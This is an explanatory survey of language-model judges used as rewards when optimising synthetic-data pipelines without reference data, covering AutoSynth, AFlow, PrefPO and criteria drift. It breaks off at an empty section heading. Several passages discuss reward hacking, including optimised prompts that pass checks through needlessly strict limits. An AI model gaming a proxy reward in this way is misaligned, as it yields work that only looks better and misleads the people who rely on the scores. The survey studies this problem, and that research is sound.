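# Language-model judges as the reward for improving data-generation pipelines without reference data

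## Data-generation pipelines and the missing reference data

A data-generation pipeline is a program that makes a language model write examples for training another model. It combines prompts, which are written instructions to the language model, with ordinary code. The code determines which prompt to send and when, feeds one answer into the next prompt, throws out failures and saves the rest. Developers use these pipelines because having people write training examples is slow and expensive. The output, called synthetic data, is now standard in training language models.

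Improving a pipeline automatically requires a score for each version. If people have already labelled examples of good output, known as reference data, the score can come from comparing the pipeline's output with those examples. Without reference data, other language models can provide the score by grading the output or the pipeline itself.

A small example will help. A third-grader who struggles with mathematics asks for help reviewing conversions between millimetres and decimetres. Bi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AutoSynth*, put this request to three models while testing AutoSynth, their system for improving pipelines. A pipeline that produces training data for such requests might work like this:

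1. Code draws a pupil's profile and a topic from two lists.
2. A first prompt asks a language model to explain the topic to that pupil.
3. A second prompt asks it to recompute every conversion in the explanation.
4. Code drops any explanation that fails the check and stores the others next to the pupil's question.

Running the program about a thousand times with different profiles and topics produces a dataset. Bi and colleagues call such a program a workflow and write it as W = ⟨P, C⟩, where P is the prompts and C is the Python code.

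### Training on generated examples

The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning. A developer further trains a model that already has general abilities, called the student model, on the stored pairs. For each pair, training adjusts the student's parameters to make the stored answer more probable, word by word, as a reply to the question. Bi and colleagues trained Qwen-Instruct-32B for three passes over 1,000 generated examples per task.

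This procedure doesn't test whether stored answers are good, so the student can learn their mistakes as well as their manner. One of Bi and colleagues' students, trained on data from an expert's hand-designed pipeline, greeted a third-grader warmly and promised a magic trick, but then taught that 1,000 millimetres make a decimetre, when the correct number is 100. They present this as evidence for automated optimisation. One answer is weak evidence, since the mistake could have come from the data or from the student, and the same model without fine-tuning got the conversion right.

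Changing only the prompt given to a generator can change how well a model trained on its output performs. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had one small model rewrite the same web text under twelve different prompts, mixed each result half and half with original web text, and trained a fresh 1.2-billion-parameter model on each mixture. The average score over twelve benchmarks ranged from 11.81, for a prompt that asked for textbook-like passages, to 15.31, for one that asked for mathematical word problems with worked solutions. A generator 27 times larger, with the better prompt, reached only 14.76. The experiment concerned pretraining, the first and largest phase of a model's training, so the figures do not transfer to fine-tuning on a thousand examples.

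Finding good instructions by hand is slow. *Optimsyn* (2026) describes the common routine, in which people write quality rules, generate data, train a model, inspect the outcome and revise, guided mainly by tacit experience. The expert Bi and colleagues recruited for comparison spent five to seven hours on each pipeline.

Some later systems train the student by reinforcement learning instead, which needs a score where supervised fine-tuning needs a stored answer. The model answers the same question several times, each answer receives a number, the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers likelier. Suppose four explanations of decimetres score 2, 3, 3 and 4. Under GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, each score counts relative to the group's mean of 3. The explanation with a 4 gains probability, the one with a 2 loses it, and the other two give no push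 either way. If all four score 0, there is nothing to learn from. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the general objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to question x, and the KL term measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a fixed earlier version, π_ref. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for this movement.

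Automatic pipeline improvement uses a reward to guide changes to a pipeline's prompts and code rather than to a model's parameters. A language model acting as the optimiser rewrites the prompts and code, the new version runs, and its reward influences which version the optimiser works on next. The student is trained only afterwards, on the finished pipeline's output.

### Rewards from labelled cases

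AutoSynth takes its search method from an earlier system, AFlow. AFlow's programs answer questions rather than write training data, but they too consist of prompts and code. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *AFlow*, state the problem as

$$W^* = \arg\max_{W \in \mathcal{S}} G(W, T)$$

where S is the space of possible programs, T the task and G an evaluation function. They did not have to invent G. They worked with six public benchmarks whose questions come with known answers or, for programming problems, with tests. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for validation, narrowed it to the problems on which scores varied most, and ran every candidate program on those cases five times. The mean score was the reward: the share of problems solved in mathematics, the share of programs that passed their tests in coding, and F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, in question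 answering.

On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the search started from a blank program with a validation score of 85.9%. Changing the code to generate several solutions and select among them raised the score to 88.7%. Adding a review step that runs Python raised it to 91.6%, and two rewordings of the prompts raised it to 93.5%. At every step, the optimiser used labelled answers to measure whether its edit had helped.

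Most automatic prompt optimisers of the period also relied on labels. *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists five earlier ones, all of which evaluated output against known answers. Researchers still use known answers where they exist. For example, *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) tests different search strategies inside AFlow and scores each candidate program on 200 labelled reading problems.

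The explanation for the third-grader has no such G. Its only checkable part is the conversion, and an optimiser rewarded for that alone could stop at "one decimetre is 100 millimetres", which is true but does little for a child who has heard it before and is still confused. A teacher could write a model explanation for comparison, but two good explanations may share few words if one uses a ruler and the other a ribbon. The developers could instead ask teachers to approve several hundred explanations, but that would mean doing by hand much of the work they wanted the pipeline to do. Bi and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. The optimiser needs labelled data before it can begin, but the purpose is to create data for a task that has none.

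They also write that all existing optimisers of such programs need labelled validation data, which is too strong. In an appendix to its 2024 preprint, *AFlow* replaced the label-based score with grades from GPT-4o and searched for programs that write a novel or propose research ideas. Three paid annotators also scored the results. On both tasks, the annotators and GPT-4o ranked the same version first out of eight, but their scores for lower-ranked versions sometimes differed widely. One version of the research-idea program averaged 17.6 points out of 20 from GPT-4o and 9.7 from the annotators. Xiang and colleagues then built a prompt optimiser that uses no labels. It runs the current best prompt and a new one on three questions, has a language model choose the better set of answers, and keeps the prompt that produced it, for about $0.15 per dataset. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) and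 *PrefPO* (2026) use model preferences in a similar way. AutoSynth extended label-free scoring to pipelines that write training data, and graded the pipeline's code and prompts as well as its output.

### Judges and criteria sets

A language model that grades or compares outputs in this way is a judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and was the first to study it systematically. A judge needs only a prompt. With a typical one, reproduced in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge rates a response from 0 to 100, considering points such as helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and replies with a single integer. For comparisons, the judge reads two responses to the same question and chooses the better one. A judge that reads the explanations of decimetres is a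 sample judge, and one that reads the prompts and code used to generate them is a pipeline judge.

Scoring one output and comparing two have different weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so 30 versions of a pipeline make 435 pairs. An optimiser can avoid most of these by comparing each new version only with the current best. Scoring each version on its own takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair, but single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Comparisons, however, give no absolute standard, so one of two explanations can win even if both wrongly say that a decimetre has 1,000 millimetres. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) treats single scores as especially important for uses such as educational feedback, which call for an absolute judgement.

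A judge's scores can contradict its pairwise comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B score responses from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The two verdicts conflicted in 23.32% of pairs, including those where the scores tied but the comparison picked a clear winner. They attribute much of this to the coarse scale, which can give answers of different quality the same score. Using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, cut the conflicts to 14.89%.

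Zheng and colleagues describe a third arrangement, in which the judge also receives a reference answer. They tested it on ten mathematics questions, showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer. Models have become far better at mathematics since 2023, so the size of the gap is out of date. But a judge without reference data still has to decide for itself what counts as correct, and its mistakes directly affect the reward.

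Developers can make the standard more explicit with a criteria set, a list of quality measures with definitions and often examples. Researchers also call this a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces that term to educational measurement and distinguishes between a single overall verdict, separate scores on several dimensions, and lists of yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no answer suits "Is the conversion correct?", but a scale is better for "Can a third-grader follow the language?" In AutoSynth, each criterion has a name, a definition, a good example and a bad one.

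To turn such a list into one reward, Shan and Shao give the weighted sum

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

in which s is the score of answer y on criterion c_k and w_k is that criterion's weight. Suppose the criteria are a correct conversion, suitable language and encouragement, each worth between 0 and 1. The magic-trick explanation might earn 0, 1 and 1, and a drier but correct one 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With equal weights they tie at 0.67. With half the weight on correctness and a quarter on each of the others, the correct explanation wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The marks are invented, but any real criteria set involves the same choice, and somebody or some model has to make it.

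The resulting number is a proxy score, a stand-in for the quality that people want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If encouragement raises the score more than correct arithmetic does, an optimiser will tend to produce encouraging explanations. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy score rises but the explanations stay the same or get worse.

### What "dataset-free" means

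Bi and colleagues call their reward dataset-free. The term means only that the system never grades a generated explanation by comparing it with a reference explanation that a person wrote or approved. Human information still enters the system in other ways.

The most obvious human input is the task description, which somebody has to write. In AutoSynth, a person also reads the first version of the pipeline and five to ten of its samples and comments on them. This is repeated for one to three rounds and takes about half an hour in all. The optimiser uses the comments to revise the prompts and code. Later output is not compared with the samples, so the method still counts as working without reference data, but the person's taste has shaped the pipeline from which later optimisation starts.

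A pipeline without reference data can also work from source documents. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta that writes research questions from more than 10,000 computer science papers, and legal questions from court opinions and other public legal documents. For each research question, a language model also writes a "reference answer" and a set of criteria. This answer is not reference data in the sense used here, because no person has labelled or approved it. But people wrote the papers it is based on, and those papers supply facts that the model would otherwise have to recall or invent.

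Zheng and colleagues argued that chat models could serve as judges partly because developers had often trained them on human preferences. So even when a judge's prompt contains no approved explanation of decimetres, its scores still reflect many people's views of what a helpful answer looks like, though probably not the views of third-grade teachers.

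## How judge scores steer the search for a better pipeline

AutoSynth starts its search from the pipeline that a person has reviewed and the optimiser has revised, and stores it as the root of a tree. Each node is a complete pipeline with its own prompts and Python code, and each branch records the edit that turned one pipeline into the next. In the decimetre example, the root could be the four-step program, and one of its children could be the same program with an extra prompt that asks for a practice question.

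### One round of AutoSynth

Each round adds one pipeline to the tree. AutoSynth first chooses a parent from the three pipelines with the highest rewards so far. Bi and colleagues make each pipeline's chance proportional to its reward R:

$$p_i = \frac{R(W_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{3} R(W_j)}$$

Suppose the three rewards are 4.2, 4.0 and 3.8. Dividing each by their sum, 12, gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The rule barely favours the best candidate, because the differences between good pipelines are small compared with the rewards. Even a pipeline with a reward of 4.8 would become the parent only 40% of the time if the other two had rewards of 3.6.

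The optimiser, Claude Sonnet 3.7, then receives the task description, the parent's full code and prompts, suggestions for improving them, and a record of earlier edits to the same parent. It makes one targeted change to the parent, such as adding a step that checks the arithmetic, and writes a short description of the change.

The new pipeline produces five to ten samples. GPT-5 writes them and also acts as the sample judge, grading each one from 1 to 5 against a criteria set that it writes afresh every round. Claude, as the pipeline judge, grades the code and prompts it has just written. The reward is the average of the two scores:

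$$R(W) = 0.5 \cdot \mathrm{Score}_{\mathrm{sample}}(W) + 0.5 \cdot \mathrm{Score}_{\mathrm{pipeline}}(W)$$

The reward is the average of the sample score and the pipeline score, so scores of 4.4 and 4.0 give a reward of 4.2. Bi and colleagues use the average to keep out both fragile programs that happen to produce good samples and elegant programs that produce mediocre ones. But because the two scores have equal weight, better error handling that adds 0.4 to the pipeline score raises the reward as much as a 0.4 gain in the explanations, even though the third-graders they are written for never see the code. Other rewards can drive a similar loop. The outer loop of Meta's Autodata, for example, relies on how other models handle the data.

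Finally, AutoSynth stores the exact reward in the new node and adds a record of the edit, the reward and the judge's comments to the parent and every pipeline above it. The next time the optimiser works on that parent, it can look up that the practice question brought the reward down to 3.9 and see why. The search ends when the top three rewards settle to within 0.05, or after 30 rounds. Most tasks took 15 to 25 rounds. The pipeline with the highest reward then generates the training set.

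### How this differs from standard tree search

Bi and colleagues call their procedure Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. In a game, each node is a position on the board. The standard method estimates a position's value by playing many partly random games from it to the end, and each result updates the averages of all the positions on the path back to the root. To decide which move to explore next, many programs pick the one with the highest value of

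$$\frac{w_i}{n_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where n_i is the number of games played through move i, w_i is how many of them it won, and N is the number of games played through the parent position. The first term is the average result. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with few games behind them. Suppose one move has won 6 games out of 10 and another 1 out of 2. With c = 1.4, the first gets 1.30 and the second 2.06, so the program explores the second move, despite its lower average.

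*FlowScout* (2026), which optimises programs that call tools, does this bookkeeping by storing a visit count, a total reward and the mean reward at each node. AutoSynth uses neither the averages nor the bonus. Dropping the averages makes sense because a pipeline has its own score as soon as it has run, and a bad edit in one of its children does not make it worse. A Go position, by contrast, has no result of its own until the game ends, so its value has to come from what follows.

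Dropping the bonus is riskier because AutoSynth never revises a reward and the tree only grows, so a pipeline that falls out of the top three can never become a parent again. That pipeline might still have been the best starting point for further edits, or its few samples might have been unlucky. *AFlow* and *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) guard against this by keeping the initial program eligible in every round. *AFlow*'s rule can also separate candidates much more sharply. It divides 20% of the probability equally and the other 80% according to an exponential function of the scores. If three candidates scored 93.5%, 91.6% and 88.7%, and the blank starting program scored 85.9%, their chances of being selected would be 0.53, 0.28, 0.12 and 0.07.

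AutoSynth's flatter rule has the advantage of not giving much weight to differences that may be luck. Suppose the explanations from a single pipeline vary in quality with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The mean of five of them then has a standard error of 0.22, which adds about 0.11 to the uncertainty of the reward. The difference between two such pipelines has a standard error of about 0.16, so a gap of 0.2 is weak evidence that one is better, and the stopping threshold of 0.05 is well within the noise. But the last step picks the pipeline with the highest of up to 31 rewards, and part of the winner's lead will often come from a lucky batch. *AFlow* reduced this problem by running each candidate five times.

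### Why comments may guide the search more than numbers

The reward determines which pipelines can become parents and which one is chosen in the end, but it gives little help in deciding how to edit them. A score of 3.8 alone doesn't show whether the explanations are too long, too cold or wrong, whereas a comment that they use the word "convert" without explaining it points to a specific change in a prompt. Since the selection rule treats the top three pipelines almost alike, much of the search's direction has to come from how the optimiser uses such comments.

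Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) argue in *Feedback Descent* that a preference between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, while a written critique can also suggest how to improve the output. They compare this advantage to knowing the slope of a hillside instead of only testing points on it. Their system keeps the best version so far and a growing history of critiques.

In one experiment, GPT-5-mini compared computer-drawn pictures of four subjects in five styles. The baseline model was given the judge's full criteria but no feedback. After five rounds of feedback, *Feedback Descent* won at least half of the comparisons in all 20 combinations of subject and style, and every comparison in 13 of them. Having the criteria was evidently not enough to match these results, although the extra attempts could explain part of the gain.

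*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) better isolates the effect of the comments. In its experiments, a model learns from a judge's critiques of its answers. Results were generally worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) found that optimisers with feedback usually beat those that only ask a model to improve the prompt. But in a test where performance should have dropped if the feedback worked like a gradient, it found no significant drop. So comments can help without working the way Lee and colleagues suggest.

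Written comments can also make the results worse. *MoMHa* (2026) gave an optimiser three kinds of feedback on a text-classification task. With scores alone, the best accuracy was 41.0%. Adding a written summary lowered it to 34.9%, while a full record of what the program had done on each example raised it to 57.0%. This is probably because a summary hides which of the program's several model calls went wrong.

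AutoSynth's comments fall in between. It joins the judge's reasons for individual grades together instead of summarising them, which preserves their detail. But the optimiser does not receive a record of the run's intermediate steps. If a wrong conversion reaches the final explanation, the judge can point it out, but the optimiser's inputs do not show whether the recomputing prompt introduced the mistake or missed it. Bi and colleagues did not test AutoSynth without the comments, so it is unknown how much the comments contribute.

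### Choosing which prompts to compare

AutoSynth scores each pipeline in a single round. The Prompt Duel Optimizer focuses mostly on determining which candidate is really better. It works on single prompts, not whole pipelines, and its judge compares answers in pairs.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* treats the search for a better prompt as a dueling-bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler looks for the best of several slot machines and pays for every pull. In the dueling version, the gambler plays two machines at a time and learns only which did better. Here the machines are prompts, and the search tries to limit calls to the judge. It looks for the Copeland winner, which is the prompt that beats the largest number of others more than half the time. A prompt that beats all the others would be better, but one may not exist, since A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

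A method called Double Thompson Sampling picks each pair:

1. For every prompt, it counts the opponents that the prompt could still plausibly beat more than half the time. It keeps the prompts with the highest count.
2. For each of these, it draws a random win probability against every opponent. After W wins and L losses, the draw comes from a Beta(W + 1, L + 1) distribution, which is wide after a few duels and narrow after many. The prompt with the most draws of at least 0.5 becomes the first contestant.
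3. It rules out the opponents that this prompt clearly beats, makes a fresh draw for each of the rest, and picks the opponent with the highest draw.
4. The judge compares the two prompts' answers to a batch of questions, and the wins go into the record.

Suppose that after ten rounds, prompt A is the first contestant. It has won 40 of its 50 duels with B and 14 of 25 with C, and has had none with D. Even a cautious estimate of A's win rate against B is 0.56, so B is excluded. The win rate drawn for C will probably be near 0.44. The one drawn for D can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so D has a 56% chance of being chosen for the next duel. The method therefore uses its calls on strong prompts whose ranking is still uncertain.

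In the main experiments, the optimiser started with 20 prompts for each reasoning task and ran 30 rounds of 25 duels. Spread evenly, these 750 duels would cover each of the 190 possible pairs only about four times. After rounds 10 and 20, the optimiser dropped the ten weakest prompts and added ten variants of the top three. These rewrites followed general tips, such as changing the tone or adding an example, and did not use the judge's reasons for its verdicts.

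The researchers also tested judging by comparison against judging by single scores, using a fixed pool of 50 prompts for answering web search questions. Comparisons picked the better prompt in seven of eight combinations of judge model and task. This is some evidence against scoring candidates one at a time, as AutoSynth does, though AutoSynth's scores come with comments and the scores in this test did not.

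### Rewriting the loser

In each of 15 rounds, PrefPO draws two prompts at random from a pool and runs both. The judge reads the two sets of outputs along with a plain-language description of what they should achieve, picks the better set, and explains what the other lacks. The optimiser then uses this explanation to rewrite the losing prompt. The new version joins the pool, and both original prompts stay in it.

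Rewriting the losing prompt makes sense because the judge's criticism applies mostly to it, and a repaired loser can overtake the winner. *PrefPO* also hides both prompts from the judge, so the judge grades only their outputs. A prompt for "a warm, accurate explanation for a struggling child" gets credit only if the explanations it produces are warm and accurate. AutoSynth's pipeline judge instead reads the prompts and code and estimates how well they are likely to work.

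Two further experiments suggest that ranking prompts matters less in PrefPO than editing them. A variant that gave prompts chess-style ratings and always compared the top two did no better than random pairing. The researchers suspect that one verdict per comparison is too little evidence for a useful ranking. In the other experiment, they started with GPT-4o as both judge and optimiser and upgraded one at a time to GPT-5. Upgrading the judge raised the success rate by 6.1 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for the optimiser.

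### Results with and without labels

Both papers use tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems with known answers. But "label-free" means different things in the two papers. The Prompt Duel Optimizer's label-free runs used no labels until the final test. In PrefPO's, the judge didn't see the answers, but the researchers still used labelled questions to choose the final prompt.

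| System | What the labels did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Duel Optimizer | Nothing | Best of five label-free methods on 13 of 16 tasks |
| Prompt Duel Optimizer | Chose the final prompt | Best of four methods on 9 of 16 tasks, against three that used labels throughout |
| PrefPO | Chose the final prompt | Average accuracy of 83.9% on nine tasks |
| PrefPO | Informed the judge and chose the final prompt | Average accuracy of 87.5% on the same tasks |

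For comparison, GPT-4o, the model PrefPO was writing prompts for, averaged 71.3% with a simple prompt and 82.9% with a few worked examples. Label-free PrefPO therefore scored well above the simple prompt but only one point above the worked examples.

Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On a task that asks which shape a string of drawing commands produces, the Prompt Duel Optimizer reached 59.8% without labels and 71.2% when labels were used to choose the final prompt. Its judge, Llama-3.3-70B, was barely better than chance, picking the right answer 59% of the time when two prompts gave different answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the right answer 87% of the time, and the optimiser found better prompts with it as the judge.

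PrefPO had the same problem on a task about ambiguous pronouns, where it scored 81.8% with labels and 67.7% without. Without labels, the judge identified the better prompt only about half the time, and the average rewrite made the prompt worse. More examples didn't help because the judge couldn't identify the correct answers.

Results were much better on IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 requests with explicit rules, such as a minimum length or a banned word. The judge picked the better prompt 82% of the time, and the average rewrite raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points. After optimisation, 82.4% of the prompts passed all 20 trial runs, though some passed by imposing needlessly strict limits, a form of reward hacking.

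A program can check the answers to most of these tasks, so the researchers could tell when a judge was steering the search in the wrong direction. Explanations for a third-grader mostly lack such checkable answers and have few rules as explicit as a word limit, so the search will probably work less well for them than it did on IFEval-Hard.

The web search questions come closer, since their answers are free text. Another model graded the final answers against ones that people had written. On one group of questions, prompts from the Prompt Duel Optimizer scored 4.68 out of 5, and prompts from Xiang and colleagues' earlier optimiser scored 4.50. Four other judge models ranked the two optimisers in the same order, with gaps of 0.09 to 0.20. Ten volunteers compared 20 pairs of answers to which the original grader had given different scores, and on average 87% of them preferred the answer it had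 scored higher. But these questions had reference answers to grade against, which AutoSynth's judges do not have.

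## Scoring the generated samples

The sample score makes up half of AutoSynth's reward. It depends on both the samples and the criteria that GPT-5 writes each round.

### How the sample judge works

Bi and colleagues prompt GPT-5 to act as an expert in the field and propose measures that suit both the task description and the samples. For the third-grader's question, one measure could be "everyday comparison", defined as linking each unit to an object the child can picture. Its good example might be "a decimetre is about as long as a crayon", and its bad one "a decimetre is a tenth of a metre". The judge can compare a sample with these examples when deciding between a 3 and a 4.

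GPT-5 writes three such sets independently, and AutoSynth keeps the one that overlaps most in meaning with the other two. Suppose sets 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.8, sets 1 and 3 of 0.6, and sets 2 and 3 of 0.5. The average overlaps are 0.7 for set 1, 0.65 for set 2 and 0.55 for set 3, so AutoSynth keeps set 1. Bi and colleagues do this to filter out odd measures that the model happened to produce once. But it can discard a good measure too, such as whether the child could now do a conversion alone, if only set 3 includes it. And since all three sets come from the same model and prompt, they probably have the same gaps.

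The judge then gives every sample a grade from 1 to 5 on every measure, with a short reason, and AutoSynth averages the grades:

$$\mathrm{Score}_{\mathrm{sample}}(W) = \frac{1}{|D_W|\,|M_t|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_{ij}$$

Here D_W is the batch of samples from pipeline W, M_t is the criteria set written in round t, and s_ij is the grade of sample i on measure j. With invented grades for five explanations, the calculation looks like this:

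| Explanation | Correct conversion | Suitable language | Encouragement | Everyday comparison | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.50 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.50 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.50 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Mean | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 4.15 |

The sample score is 4.15. Explanation C, which resembles the magic-trick explanation, scores higher than explanation D, which is correct but dry, even though C gets the lowest possible grade for its conversion. AutoSynth weights every measure equally, so the importance of correctness depends on how many other measures GPT-5 writes. The conversion counts for a quarter of the score when there are four measures, but only an eighth when there are eight.

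### Why AutoSynth rewrites the criteria

A fixed set of criteria becomes less useful as pipelines improve. Once every explanation has a correct conversion and suitable language, they all score 5 on those criteria, and the scores no longer distinguish one pipeline from another. This can happen quickly when a model trains against fixed criteria. In *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, scores on fixed criteria reached the mid-90s (in percent) within about 25 training steps and stayed there.

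Bi and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law as a reason to change the target, and hope that new criteria will keep up with the improving pipelines. For example, once explanations are not only correct but also use clear analogies, GPT-5 could add a measure called "Analogy Clarity".

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give a mathematical argument for adding criteria during reinforcement learning. Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of many criteria, and that the list in use contains only some of them. Then

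$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

where g_U is the direction in which the true reward would push the model's parameters, g_R is the direction in which the incomplete list pushes them, and w_I holds the weights of the missing criteria. The square root measures how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The more weight the missing criteria carry, the further training can go in the wrong direction. But the result assumes that every criterion already on the list is a genuine one with the right weight. It doesn't cover a judge that adds a bad measure or drops a good one.

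AutoSynth can do both, because GPT-5 writes the criteria from scratch in every round. Bi and colleagues describe the process as co-evolution, in which the idea of quality improves along with the pipelines. But they list the task description and the current samples as inputs for writing the criteria, not the previous criteria. A measure survives only if GPT-5 generates it again, so the criteria in round 18 may differ from those in round 17 without refining them.

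### People change their criteria too

There is good evidence that people also need to see outputs before they know what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic checks. Most worked on a prompt that extracts the names of people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading the outputs also changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

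Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted their existing ones. Two at first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One participant who had chosen criteria before grading said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

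This supports AutoSynth's practice of writing criteria after reading samples. But the participants also changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues compare them to teachers who adjust a marking scheme partway through a pile of assignments and then regrade the ones already marked. AutoSynth changes its criteria every round but never regrades earlier samples.

The participants in the proper-noun example may also have lowered their standard to match what the model could do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this question after observing similar changes. Domain experts who had already written criteria from their own knowledge added ones about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. They may have discovered something they cared about, or they may have just reacted to how those particular outputs looked. Experts can at least draw on knowledge from outside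 the samples, whereas GPT-5 has only its training and a short task description. In *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), practitioners in user studies said their own work risked circularity, where criteria derived from a model are used to judge that same model.

### Scores from different yardsticks

Suppose in the next round GPT-5 keeps the four measures in the table and adds "warns about a common mistake". Explanations A and D get a 2 on it, and the others get a 1. The total is 90 points over 25 grades, so the sample score for the same five explanations falls from 4.15 to 3.60. The reward falls by almost 0.28, over five times the threshold that AutoSynth uses to decide when to stop, although neither the pipeline nor its output has changed.

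AutoSynth never does this calculation, because each pipeline keeps the score from its own round. A pipeline that scored 4.3 in round 6 therefore ranks above one that scored 4.1 in round 18. The earlier pipeline may be better, or it may have been scored on easier criteria. If the criteria become stricter over time, they favour old pipelines, and the search can end by selecting an old pipeline when a later one is better. If GPT-5 instead fits the criteria more and more closely to the samples it sees, they would favour new pipelines. The stored scores alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

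*DRACO* illustrates how large the effect can be. In its two training setups with changing criteria, scores averaged 66.9% and 74.2%. When the researchers rescored the full system's outputs on fixed criteria, the score was 91.3%. Part of this gap is deliberate, since the model that writes the changing criteria is told to look for ones that at least one answer is likely to fail. Telling a model to write demanding criteria can evidently change a score by more than most improvements do.

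Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), three of whom had co-written AutoSynth, warn in *ELMES+* that when criteria and data change together, a higher score may reflect better data or a different standard. Like AutoSynth, their system rewrites a data-generating prompt and its criteria in a loop, but with more restrictions. It can revise a measure's description and examples, but not its name or weight. It also freezes a few question-answer pairs after the first round and grades them again with later criteria. If the scores for these pairs change a lot, the standard has probably changed.

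As a further safeguard, ELMES+ saves the version with the best average score and returns to it when a later version scores lower. This safeguard is less convincing because it compares scores from different rounds, which works only if the scoring standard has stayed roughly the same.

Shan and Shao propose a formal version of the frozen-sample check. For a criterion c_k at training step t, they define

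$$\mathrm{Drift}(c_k,t) = 1 - \mathrm{corr}\big(s_t(c_k,x,y),\, s_0(c_k,x,y)\big)$$

where s_0 and s_t are the scores of the same frozen answers at the start and at step t. Nobody has yet validated the measure empirically, and it would miss part of AutoSynth's problem. If the judge becomes stricter and takes half a point off every answer, the correlation is still 1 and the drift is 0. That would be harmless for ranking answers graded together, but AutoSynth compares absolute scores from different rounds. For this purpose, it is better to check how far the average score of the frozen answers has moved, as ELMES+ does.

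### Rescoring and direct comparison

The simplest remedy is to grade old samples again. AutoSynth could store the batches from its top three pipelines and score them against each new criteria set. With eight samples per batch, it would grade 24 extra samples per round but generate no extra ones. If the pipeline from round 6 dropped from 4.3 to 3.9 under the criteria of round 18, it would rank below the new pipeline, which scored 4.1. But GPT-5 wrote those criteria after reading only the new pipeline's samples, which could favor that pipeline. It would be fairer to let GPT-5 read samples from both pipelines before writing the criteria.

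*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how rescoring can test a result. The researchers graded emotional-support conversations on a 10-point scale, and their system expanded its own rubric from 7 dimensions to 11. On knowing when not to give advice, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points below GPT-4.1 on the original rubric and 2.53 points below when they scored the same responses on the expanded one, so the finding did not depend on the version of the rubric.

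Keeping some measures fixed takes less work. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for testing models in high-stakes fields, treats a revised rubric as a different measuring instrument and allows comparisons between versions only on dimensions that stayed the same. In the example above, the four original measures still average 4.15 after a fifth is added. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping broad dimensions such as factuality throughout and changing only the detailed items. For the third-grader, "correct conversion" could stay for the whole search while measures of style are added or dropped.

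Direct comparison avoids stored scores. The judge reads samples from two pipelines together, applies the same criteria to both, and picks the better batch. Reinforcement learning with GRPO similarly compares answers within a group. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, writes a new rubric at each turn of a conversation but scores all the candidate answers for that turn under the same one. If a stricter rubric lowers scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2 by half a point each, their distances from the group mean don't change, and neither does the training signal. AutoSynth also uses criteria that change, but without this protection.

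### Does regeneration help AutoSynth?

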